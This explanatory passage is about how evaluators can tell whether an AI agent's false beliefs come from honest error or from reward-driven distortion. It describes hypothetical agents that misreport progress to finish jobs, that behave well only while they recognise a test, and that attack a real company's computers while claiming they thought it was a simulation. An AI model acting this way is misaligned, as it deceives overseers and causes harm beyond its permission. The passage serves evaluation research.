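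The test also can't detect a distortion that stays the same whatever the stakes. Such a distortion would look like the honest error in the table, and only a comparison with outcomes would reveal it. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible example, a moderate tendency towards benevolent answers that ran in the same direction across models, especially on matters of social approval, safety and harm avoidance. Letting models think before answering reduced the tendency in all three models tested.

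Outcomes can show that a belief is wrong, but to find out whether a value made it wrong, an evaluator needs to compare the agent's errors across different jobs. Suppose an agent overestimates how many folders are abandoned when clearing a server, how many faults it has fixed when repairing code, and how many invoices match when closing the accounts. Each error lets it finish the job, whereas ignorance would probably also produce some inconvenient errors. If a version of the model from before the rewards began shows no such pattern, that is good evidence that the rewards caused it.

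Deliberate misreporting is harder to deal with. An agent that recognises the test could say 0.70 in every condition, pay to protect the files, leave the folder alone, and go back to deleting such folders once the test is over. The evaluator can make the test resemble ordinary work, compare its results with decisions the agent made when it had no reason to suspect a test, or use a truth probe to look for a belief the agent isn't stating. Each makes deception more difficult, but no set of answers and choices can rule it out.

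### When a developer explains what its agent believed

The four diagnoses can also help readers interpret a developer's account of an accident. Suppose a developer tests an agent's security skills on what should be a simulated network, but a setup mistake gives the agent access to a real company's computers, and it attacks them. The developer later explains that the agent believed the computers were part of the simulation.

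That could well be an honest error. The agent's instructions may have said that everything it could reach was simulated, and it may have had little evidence to the contrary. But the same explanation would fit an agent whose goal had distorted its belief, so that it saw signs of a real company and dismissed them because it would have had to stop if the target were real.

The agent may instead have been 90 per cent confident that the target was simulated, and attacked despite the harm an attack on a real company would do. Its belief would then have been reasonable, but it would have required far too little confidence before attacking. Or it may have misreported its belief, writing "this is only a simulation" because its training rewarded attacks that followed such sentences, whatever it had worked out about the target.

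An explanation that the agent thought the attack was *permitted* is even harder to assess, because the agent may have misread its instructions or adopted a convenient standard for what they allowed.

The developer can't use the agent's written reasoning to decide between these explanations, because each of them has to account for that reasoning too. The developer could learn more by saving the record up to the moment before the attack and running copies of the agent from that point in a sealed environment. Some copies would earn points for attacking the target, and others for reporting that it was real. If both groups thought a simulation equally likely, the reward for attacking probably didn't create the belief. The developer would still have to work out whether the belief was reasonable given the agent's evidence, and how sure the agent needed to be before it acted.
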